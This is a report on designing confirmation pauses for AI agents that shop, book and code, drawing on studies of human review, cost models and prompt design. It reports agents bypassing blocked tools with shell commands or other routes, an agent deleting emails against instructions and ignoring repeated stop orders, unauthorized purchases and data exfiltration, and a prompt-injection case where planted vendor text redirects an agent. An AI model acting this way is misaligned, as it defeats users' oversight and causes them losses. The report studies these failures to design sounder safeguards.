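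Users also chose which mode to work in, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If many users did that, the manual sessions would have involved riskier work than the auto mode sessions. The experiment with the testers is better evidence on this point because both reviewers judged the same commands.

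### Checking finished work

People have to answer a permission prompt in the middle of a task. They might catch more harmful actions when they sit down to check the agent's finished work.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that broke a requirement but passed the automated checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 39% of these defects (28 of the 71 with usable results).

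That rate is much better than in Anthropic's test, although reviewing code for several minutes is a different task from answering a prompt. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A user's statement that she checked an order is therefore weak evidence that the order is right.

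People seemed more alert after a visible mistake, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the automated checks had failed. They fixed only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. That second result comes from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller. If the pattern is real, an office manager who catches her agent ordering the wrong paper will check the next order carefully but may relax after one correct delivery.

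Knowledge of the subject helped more than familiarity with agents. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely delegated.

### What went wrong in reported file losses

Experiments measure how people respond to a prompt they see, but in real incidents there is often no prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, such as a deleted home directory. The rest described a demonstrated attack or a weakness that had not yet caused damage.

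Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to make a decision (six reports fell into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it doesn't show the code in that file, so even a user who read it carefully wouldn't know what the code would do.

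So in most of these 105 cases, there was no warning to overlook. The analysis has no category for people who saw a clear prompt and approved it anyway. Such cases surely exist, but people may be reluctant to post about them. People are also more likely to publicly report dramatic losses, and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place over the same period. The counts help explain how the reported failures arose, but they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

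The reports also show that blocking an action doesn't always prevent it. When the software denied agents their built-in tool for deleting files, some deleted the files with a shell command instead. A study that counts every refusal as a success may therefore overstate how much harm people prevent. Similarly, if a user rejects a shopping agent's mistaken order for 100 boxes, the agent could try to place the same order at another shop.

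### What programmers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve them by default. A third had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

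These answers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test. If half the testers had read the dangerous prompt carefully and understood it, about half should have refused it. Perhaps fewer people read prompts than say they do, or reading a command often isn't enough to recognize the danger. The two groups also differed, as Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people unusually interested in permissions.

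Three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if dangerous actions look dangerous, but they may not. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated various ways an agent can fail and considered the more severe failures harder to notice. They were rating described scenarios, so the results don't show what they would have caught. An order for 100 boxes is a fairly good example of the problem, since its prompt differs from the one for 10 by only a few digits.

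### Few studies of shoppers

Few studies have examined how ordinary consumers oversee an agent's purchases. The closest one is small and predates the shopping services released in 2026. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied how people cope with *dark patterns*, website designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box that favors the seller. Each of the 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites, doing eight others, with shopping among the tasks. Participants could pause a recording or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

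People supervising the agent avoided manipulation more often than people working alone on 10 of the 16 dark patterns, equally often on four and less often on two. For example, they avoided preselected options that harmed the user 80% of the time, compared with 33% for people working alone. However, only about a dozen people saw each pattern in each condition. Operator was also fairly good at avoiding some of the patterns itself, so the improvement isn't due only to human vigilance.

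Tang and colleagues also observed that participants almost always examined the agent's action when the agent explicitly asked for approval, such as before placing an order. This is the most hopeful finding for purchase confirmations, but it doesn't show that participants would have caught a wrong number. They also had fictional personal details and watched one short task at a time in a supervised video call, so they had little opportunity to get bored.

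Supervising the agent narrowed what participants noticed. Several looked only at the product it had picked. One accepted its choice of trash bags and only realized when they revisited the site that the bags might be too small. A confirmation showing the right quantity and price would not have helped much, because the doubtful choice of product came earlier.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an actual shopping error that a user missed. Twelve employees of a large technology company used a web agent for several tasks, including adding a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to an online cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items, but the cart contained only two. The participant missed the error because they read the log and believed it, though the restaurant's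 cart would have shown the mistake.

Two other studies involve more people but don't fill the gap. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised an agent on live websites under four oversight arrangements. The arrangement had a more reliable effect on how often participants encountered a problematic action than on whether they could correct it once it was visible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared interface designs by having 80 volunteers make a total of 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions.

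No published study seems to have measured how often shoppers catch a wrong quantity before an agent places an order with their money. Anthropic's early-session figure of 17% is probably a better starting estimate than the 5% after 50 prompts, since few people approve 50 purchases in one sitting. Shoppers may well do better than 17%, but a company that relies on a confirmation screen to catch its agent's errors has no evidence yet that they do.

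## Choosing where the agent should pause

Every confirmation takes the user's time, but it prevents a loss only if the order is wrong and the user notices. If users notice errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, many confirmations aren't worth the time they take. Simple arithmetic helps to show which steps deserve a confirmation, though a few of the inputs have to be guesses.

### When a question is worth the interruption

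Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss that stopping it would avoid, d the catch rate, and c the cost of asking. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c and still suffers the loss whenever they miss the error, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is the cheaper option when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that 2% of an agent's orders are wrong and that each wrong order costs $40 in return freight and staff time. Suppose also that the user takes 30 seconds to check an order, which costs $0.25 at $30 an hour. If the user catches 80% of wrong orders, asking them to check each order saves an average of $0.64 per order, so the agent should ask. If the user catches only 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test, asking saves $0.11, which is less than the check costs. The break-even catch rate is about 31%.

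L is the loss that remains after any other remedy, so it is often much smaller than the price of the order. If the merchant accepts returns, an office that receives 100 boxes of paper instead of 10 loses the freight and some time. If the sale is final and the office can't use the extra paper, it loses the $2,160 it paid for the 90 unwanted boxes. The table keeps p at 2% and shows how much a question saves on average:

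| Loss from a wrong order | User catches 80% | User catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0.08 | $0.01 |
| $40 | $0.64 | $0.11 |
| $2,160 | $34.56 | $5.88 |

So a low catch rate is a reason to stop asking about cheap mistakes, but not about expensive ones. Even at a catch rate of 13.6%, a question about a possible $2,160 loss is worth more than 20 times what it costs, though it reduces the expected loss only from $43.20 to about $37.

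The rule so far ignores correct orders that the user refuses by mistake. If f is the share of correct orders that the user refuses and R is the cost of each such refusal, asking pays when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

With R at $10, asking costs about $0.10 more if users refuse 1% of correct orders. If they refuse 5%, it costs $0.49 more, for a total of $0.74. This exceeds the $0.64 that asking saves when users catch 80% of $40 mistakes. A more alarming prompt might raise the share of correct orders that users refuse (f) as well as the share of mistakes they catch (d).

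The rule also treats each question separately, but users become less attentive as prompts accumulate, so an agent that asks about trivial steps makes its important questions less useful. For an order with a 2% chance of a $2,160 loss, a drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5% after 50 prompts, as in Anthropic's test, would cut the value of asking from $7.34 to $2.16. That is a loss of about $0.10 for each of the 50 earlier prompts, on top of the user's time. This estimate is rough because the test involved commands rather than orders.

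### Horvitz's thresholds

This approach goes back to 1999, when Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* used expected utility to decide when software should act for its user. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

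The first case is a choice between acting and doing nothing. Let q be the probability that the user wants the service, B the benefit of providing it when they do, and C the harm of providing it when they don't. Acting is better when q × B exceeds (1 − q) × C, which means q must be above C / (B + C). If opening an unwanted calendar window does three times as much harm as opening a wanted one does good, the program should act only when q is above 75%.

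A needless question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but when they do want the action, asking is worse than acting. A program that can ask therefore needs two thresholds for how likely it is that the user wants the action. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The thresholds also change with the circumstances. An unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting rises. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

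The rule p × d × L > c compares only asking and acting, because a user who has told an agent to buy paper has already ruled out doing nothing. It also includes the catch rate as a separate term. Horvitz's utilities could account for users who answer wrongly, but his paper doesn't treat that possibility separately.

LookOut also handled uncertainty by doing less. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. A shopping agent that is unsure about an order can likewise fill the cart and leave the purchase to the user. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with long messages before accepting help, so LookOut waited longer before interrupting them. An agent could similarly hold a question that isn't urgent until the user has finished another task.

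The hardest input to estimate is p. Users' impressions are a poor guide. In the study reported in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), many participants regarded filling a shopping cart as trivial and expected few checks, yet agents often got it wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from an agent's published accuracy and updating the estimate after each success or failure. If the starting estimate is treated as 100 past orders with two errors, one more wrong order raises it to 3 in 101, or about 3%. However, an error nobody notices would count as a success, so the estimate of p would be too low for the users who check least.

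### Scheduling checks in a long task

In many tasks, later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that books a trip might choose the wrong dates and then arrange flights, taxis and restaurants around them. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nearly everything, but if they check every step, using the agent may save them little work. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model to find the schedule of checks that takes the least time.

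They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. When something went wrong, the participants mostly followed the same sequence:

1. They *confirmed*, meaning they compared the result with what they had wanted.
2. If it looked wrong, they *diagnosed* the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake.
3. They *corrected* the agent by telling it what to do differently.
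4. The agent *redid* the work from the mistaken step onward.

The model assigns a time to each of these activities and a probability of success to each step of the task. Once a step goes wrong, every later state of the task counts as wrong too. After each step, the software either lets the agent continue or asks the user to check, and it always asks at the end.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish is

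T(i, j) = confirmation time + P(all steps up to j are right) × V(j) + the sum, over each possible first error m, of P(first error at m) × [diagnosis + correction + redo + V(m − 1)]

Here V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end under the best schedule. If the check finds no error, the user moves on from step j. If the first error was at step m, the user inspects every step from i + 1 to m and explains the mistake, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The software then replans from step m − 1, the last step known to be right.

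Since V depends on what comes later, the model works backward from the end of the task. In a five-step example, the steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time, and confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out correction time because the user eventually has to correct every error under any schedule.

After step 4, only one step is left, followed by the final check. The expected time is about 1.5 units, one for the check and the rest for a possible error. After step 3, the next check can come after step 4, for an expected total of about 3.0 units, or after step 5, for about 2.4, so waiting is better. The software records that choice, moves back to step 2 and repeats the comparison.

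In the published solution, a user who has verified step 1 should check again after step 2, after step 3, and at the end. The early checks are there because the early steps are weak. But under the printed formula, waiting from step 2 until the end costs about 3.2 units and checking after step 3 costs about 3.7, so the best plan is to check after step 2 and again at the end. The software behind the published schedule may include a cost that the formula leaves out.

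Either way, the checks come where errors are likely. In a simulation of a 16-step task in which four consecutive steps succeeded only 75% of the time, the best schedule also placed more checks among those four.

Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, running each one 5,000 times. Too few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and too many wasted the user's time. The model's schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. A developer who can't estimate every probability can probably get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks.

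### What happened when people used the schedule

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person supervised each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for the game and 7% for image editing. People spent more time on confirmations in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

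Intermediate checks helped most when the agent made an error early, cutting task time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late errors. An early error leaves more work to redo if it isn't caught, but checks made before a late error only add time.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most also disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. However, each session lasted only about 15 minutes, and people may feel differently after months of prompts.

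Users would probably save less time in practice, because every task in the timed comparison contained an error. Each participant did only one extra task without an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of all tasks would have no error, and intermediate checks would only add time to those tasks. With a more reliable agent, error-free tasks would be more common, and the average saving could disappear.

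### Where the model's assumptions break down

The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. Neither assumption holds when an agent has bought a nonrefundable ticket or sent a confidential file to a stranger. Redoing the step would produce a second ticket or email. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest adding money and risk to the model, and requiring checks on high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

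Another assumption of the model is that users recognize an error when they see it. In the first study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these involved hotels that were arguably poor choices but not clearly wrong. In the other three, participants noticed a problem in the game but didn't find the original mistake, partly because they expected the agent to fix it later. This is a far better record than in Anthropic's test, but these participants knew they were supposed to look for errors, and errors were common.

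In this model, an inattentive check can be worse than no check, because once the user approves a step, the software treats all earlier steps as correct. If the user approves a trip with the wrong dates and notices a problem two checks later, the search will start after the step that caused it.

Finally, the experiment used assumed success rates of 87.5% per step in shopping, 91% in image editing and 93% in the game. At 87.5% per step, an agent completes an eight-step task without error only about a third of the time. The assumed rates came from runs of earlier agents, and newer agents may do much better.

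The schedule includes fewer checks when the agent's steps are more reliable. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model put a check after nearly every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final one remained.

Following that last result would be a bad policy for a purchase. Even at 99% accuracy per step, about 15% of 16-step tasks contain an error, and if the agent pays at step 15, a check after step 16 comes too late to prevent the charge. When the goal is to save time, better agents need fewer checks, but they may still need one before each step that the user can't undo. The asking rule leads to the same conclusion. If the chance of a wrong order falls from 2% to 0.2% and the user catches 80% of errors, a question is worth only $0.06 when the possible loss is $40, which is less than it costs to ask,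 but it is still worth about $3.46 when the possible loss is $2,160.

### A procedure for placing the pauses

Few developers can estimate p, d and L for every action an agent might take, so they need a procedure that gets most cases right from facts that are easier to obtain. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes one called an approval gate. Software first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then lets through anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if wrong. The gate stops safe actions when the categories are too coarse, but developers have trouble keeping overly fine categories up to date.

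For an agent that buys, books, sends and deletes things, the developer can turn these ideas into five questions about the next action, in this order:

1. Is it impossible or very hard to undo? If so, the agent pauses. Permanent deletion, sent messages and nonrefundable bookings all belong here.
2. Does it commit the user's money? The agent pauses just before the call that places the order, when the quantity and total are final, unless the user has already authorized the purchase through a spending limit.
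3. Does it involve a new recipient? This could be a shop the user has never bought from, an unfamiliar delivery address, or someone outside the user's contacts. A stranger who receives goods or data by mistake may not give them back.
4. Does it depart from the instruction? The software compares the quantity, price, product and date with what the user asked for. An order for 100 boxes when the user typed 10 should trigger a pause even if returns are free.
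5. Is the agent unsure what the user wants? If "a hotel in New York" could mean Manhattan or Queens, the agent asks.

If every answer is no, the agent continues. If several answers are yes, one pause can cover them all. For example, an order for 100 boxes from a new supplier needs only one prompt that mentions the quantity, the payment and the supplier.

The first three questions mostly identify actions with a large L, and the last two those with a large p. The order matters because a program can usually answer the first three from the type of action and the user's records, without relying on the agent's judgment. The fourth is harder because instructions are often vague. The fifth depends on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty, and an agent that misreads 10 as 100 may be completely confident. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to add a pause, but the agent shouldn't skip a pause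 that an earlier question requires just because it is confident.

A developer will also have to make exceptions for small purchases. Under the asking rule, confirming the purchase of a $5 box of staples is rarely worthwhile, so an agent that paused before every payment would ask too often.

In long tasks, the agent should also check its main assumptions early, because early errors take the most work to fix. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent planning a trip recorded that it had clicked July 4 as the start date, but the screen showed July 9. Asking the user about the dates before the first booking would help more than asking about the restaurant at the end. The user may have to answer twice, once about the plan and once before payment, but the two questions can prevent different losses.

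### Why an instruction to ask first isn't enough

The simplest way to make an agent pause is to tell it to, but this can fail. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted hundreds of emails anyway before she stopped it, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

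In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that the same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text the model can handle, and the agent lost her original instruction in the process. This is her own diagnosis, but it is plausible, and it means that success on a small inbox was little evidence that the instruction would work on a large one.

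Her attempts to intervene failed as well. Screenshots show that she asked the agent from her phone at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept executing commands, and she had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. The original restriction and the orders to stop were all messages to the agent, so they worked only if the agent acted on them.

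*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. A separate program between the agent and the service it uses can enforce a pause. When the agent requests a deletion, the program holds the request until the user approves it on a screen that the agent doesn't control. Even if the agent forgets the instruction, the deletion doesn't happen without approval. A stop button should likewise cut off the agent's access instead of sending it another message.

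Yan, who wrote that study, built a program of this kind. It assigns each of the agent's tools to categories such as spending or deleting, and applies the user's rule before passing on a request. When several rules apply, it follows the strictest. It asks the user if the classification fails or is too uncertain. But a language model classifies the tools from their descriptions, so a confident misclassification could still let a harmful action through. The program also classifies the tool rather than the particular request, so it can't distinguish an email to a colleague from one to a stranger.

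For purchases, the payment system can enforce the pause, as OpenAI's wallet does with its security check. Even if the agent fails to ask for approval, it can't supply the user's face or fingerprint.

The pause has to cover every route to the same result, because an agent that can't use one tool may try another. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2026) describes how agents responded to barriers such as "access denied" errors. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the other safeguards that might have stopped the agents. Even so, a developer can't assume that an agent will stop after one refused request.

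### How often agents ask

Instructions do help, even if they can't guarantee a pause. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a written confirmation policy that specifies when they must get the user's approval, for example before purchases and some messages. In September 2026, the company published results with and without the policy for simulated office work. These are the rates of unwanted outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
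|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it shouldn't go) | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| All unwanted outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented about four in five of Sol's unauthorized transactions. It made less difference for Astra, which had fewer to prevent. OpenAI designed the tasks to be difficult, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, so the rates are much higher than most users should expect. But the remaining 4.3% is a good reason to enforce a pause before payment as well as request one.

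These figures measure bad outcomes, not how often the agents asked. For asking rates, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives more detail about an older product. In tests, the agent asked before 91.0% of the actions that called for confirmation. OpenAI considers this an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were mistakes in the scoring. For the most serious actions, the rates were higher:

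| Type of action | Share of cases in which the agent asked first |
|---|---|
| Completing a financial transaction | 100.0% |
| Editing permissions, such as who can open a document | 100.0% |
| Sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% |

A rate of 99.9% is excellent for one user but less reassuring across a whole service. If agents sent a million high-stakes messages, about 1,000 would go out without the agent first asking the user. The same product also had an enforced pause called watch mode, which stopped the agent on sensitive sites such as email and banking whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

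OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has a section on user confirmations during computer use. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has let developers write their own confirmation policies to suit their tolerance for risk, so two agents built on the same model may ask for confirmation at very different rates.

An agent can reach a 100% asking rate by asking about everything, so the rate of needless questions matters too. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the behaviors it tests for, after finding the problem in an earlier model. If developers published both rates, it would be much easier to judge whether their agents pause in the right places.

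For payments, the main weakness is probably now how few errors users catch, rather than how often the agent asks. Suppose an agent asks before 91% of the actions that need confirmation, and the user catches 13.6% of the errors they are shown. Together they stop about 12% of errors. Always asking would raise that only to 13.6%. If the user caught half of the errors instead, it would rise to about 46%, even with the agent still asking 91% of the time.

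## What a confirmation should show and ask the user to do

How many wrong orders a user catches depends partly on what the confirmation shows and what it asks the user to do. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues found that people approved 55.0% of unsafe actions with a conventional prompt, but only 24.2% with one that also showed the original instruction, the agent's earlier steps and their combined result. In hospitals, making clinicians retype a patient's details prevented more errors than making them click a button.

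### The same requests in four prompts

Hossain and colleagues studied actions that look harmless on their own. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains the raw rows.

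The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and split them into four groups of 20, each of which saw a different prompt. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 proposed actions, making 960 decisions in all. Half of the actions broke the user's instructions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

The conventional prompt briefly described the action. Another version added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A longer version also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of the agent's steps. The last version contained the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It left out whether this broke the rules.

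| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts with a stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

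Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. It's less clear that stating the consequence helped. Volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe actions when the prompt stated the consequence and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for factors such as the type of task, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower when the consequence was stated, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on several linked steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either prompt.

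The fullest prompt also doubled the decision time compared with the conventional prompt, and volunteers refused 17 of 120 legitimate actions instead of 10. Suppose, as before, that 2% of orders are wrong, the user's time is worth $30 an hour, and refusing a correct order costs $10. At the study's rates, the fullest prompt would cost about $0.71 more per order than the conventional one, mostly because of the extra refusals. It would be worth using if a wrong order cost more than about $115.

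That threshold is only a rough guide. The difference in refusals could be due to chance, and a user whose agent is usually right would probably refuse fewer orders of both kinds than volunteers who saw an unsafe action half the time. An order for paper also takes much less reading than a 12-step workflow, so a good confirmation for it should take less than 33 seconds.

### Four principles applied to the order of paper

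Hossain and colleagues based their fullest prompt on four design principles, and each has a practical use in a purchase.

The confirmation prompt should quote the user's original instruction word for word. The office manager may have typed "10 boxes" an hour ago, and a paraphrase by the agent could repeat its misreading. Software that checks the agent's actions can use the instruction too. Hossain and colleagues also tested a monitoring program that looks for violations. When they stopped it from comparing actions with the user's rules, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2% to 37.5%, and its false alarms tripled.

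**An approval should apply only to the exact action the manager approved.** The confirmation should show the quantity and price from the checkout that the merchant is about to process, not from the agent's description of it. If anything changes after the manager approves, the software should ask again. This matters on Shopify, where every update resends the quantity.

**The confirmation should show the consequence**, so the manager doesn't have to work it out from a list of steps. For this order, it should show that she would get 90 more boxes than she asked for and pay $2,160 more.

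**The user should be able to check every claim.** The prompt should link to the merchant's cart so that she can see it for herself. It should also say when information is missing. If the merchant hasn't provided its cancellation terms, for example, the prompt should list them as "unknown" instead of leaving them out, because she might take the omission to mean that she can cancel.

### A poor confirmation and a better one

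A poor confirmation for the order of 100 boxes might read:

> I found the printer paper you asked for at a great price. Shall I place the order?
>
> [Yes] [No]

The manager can't check anything here. Whether this is what she asked for is exactly what she needs to judge, but the prompt simply asserts it. A better confirmation might look like this:

| Place this order? | |
|---|---|
| **You asked for** | "Buy 10 boxes of printer paper at $24 each" |
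| **The shop's order** | **100 boxes** at $24 each |
| **Difference** | 90 more boxes than you asked for, costing an extra $2,160 |
| **Total** | **$2,612**, including $212 for tax and shipping |
| **Seller** | Harbor Office Supply (you have not bought from this shop before) |
| **Cancellation** | Free until 5 p.m. today; after that, you pay for return shipping |
| **Your options** | [Change to 10 boxes] [Order 100 boxes for $2,612] [Don't order] |

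Showing the two quantities side by side means she doesn't have to remember what she typed, and if she overlooks them, she may still notice the mistake from the total. Some evidence supports both features. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

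She can judge from the cancellation line how careful she needs to be. The buttons name the outcomes, so she sees "100 boxes" even if she only glances at the one she is about to press. The option to change the quantity addresses a complaint from the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which several participants wanted to give the agent an alternative instead of just accepting or rejecting its proposal. This version is also much closer than the poor one to the confirmation screen UETA's drafters described.

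Even the better prompt may not reveal a mistake in the manager's own request. If she typed 100 by mistake, the first two lines match and the difference is zero, which might reassure her. She would have to notice the total, or the software could add a line such as "Your last six orders were for 10 boxes."

If a program can calculate the difference between the instruction and the order, it could also send the order back to the agent before involving the user. Showing the two side by side is more useful when the instruction is too vague for a program to compare with the order, such as "get enough paper for the month".

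### When easier review creates false confidence

A clear prompt can also make people believe that a wrong answer is right. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people the results of finished tasks, summarized in three ways. People recognized 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A shopping agent could likewise report that it compared three shops and chose the cheapest, which sounds sensible, but the user couldn't tell from that report whether the quantity was right.

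The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface, with links to the evidence and a green check mark beside each requirement the agent had met. Another 12 people used both this and a standard interface. With the new one, they took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer rather than 271, and their overall accuracy was 77.1% rather than 72.9%.

The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that even that small gain came only from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. Their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. With the new interface, they were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones.

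These numbers are small, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could also use a browser to do the tasks themselves, which may have hidden some of the new interface's benefit. Still, a plausible explanation for the false confidence is that the check marks reflected the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green check mark.

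More encouragingly, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study had confidence that best matched their accuracy when they saw the fullest prompt. One likely reason is that the consequences it stated were correct. In real use, these would come from the monitoring program. It relies on recorded events instead of the agent's account, but it still makes mistakes. In a separate test, it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Hossain and colleagues want a further study that shows people deliberately wrong summaries and measures how many they catch.

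Until someone runs that study, showing evidence seems safer than showing explanations. *Waypoint* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, while sources could help them judge when to rely on it. If the agent's prompt reads "100 units, because each box holds 10 reams", for example, the explanation makes the mistake look like careful arithmetic. A link to the merchant's cart, which lists 100 boxes, would expose the mistake.

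### Clicking "yes" or typing an answer

The best evidence on what a prompt should make people do comes from hospitals, where clinicians sometimes order a drug or test for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw no extra prompt. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw a prompt with the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm them, while a third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could use the order screen.

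Compared with no prompt, the single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16% and re-entry reduced them by 40%. The 95% intervals, 2% to 28% and 29% to 50%, don't overlap. An earlier count found about 58 of these errors per 100,000 orders, so the trial also shows that a prompt can help even when it is almost always a false alarm.

The researchers counted an error when a clinician cancelled an order within 10 minutes and then placed it for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. Interviews confirmed that about 76% of these events were wrong-patient orders. But the method misses errors that nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous ones. The trial therefore shows that re-entry prevents mistakes clinicians would soon have corrected, but it is only indirect evidence that re-entry prevents the unnoticed ones.

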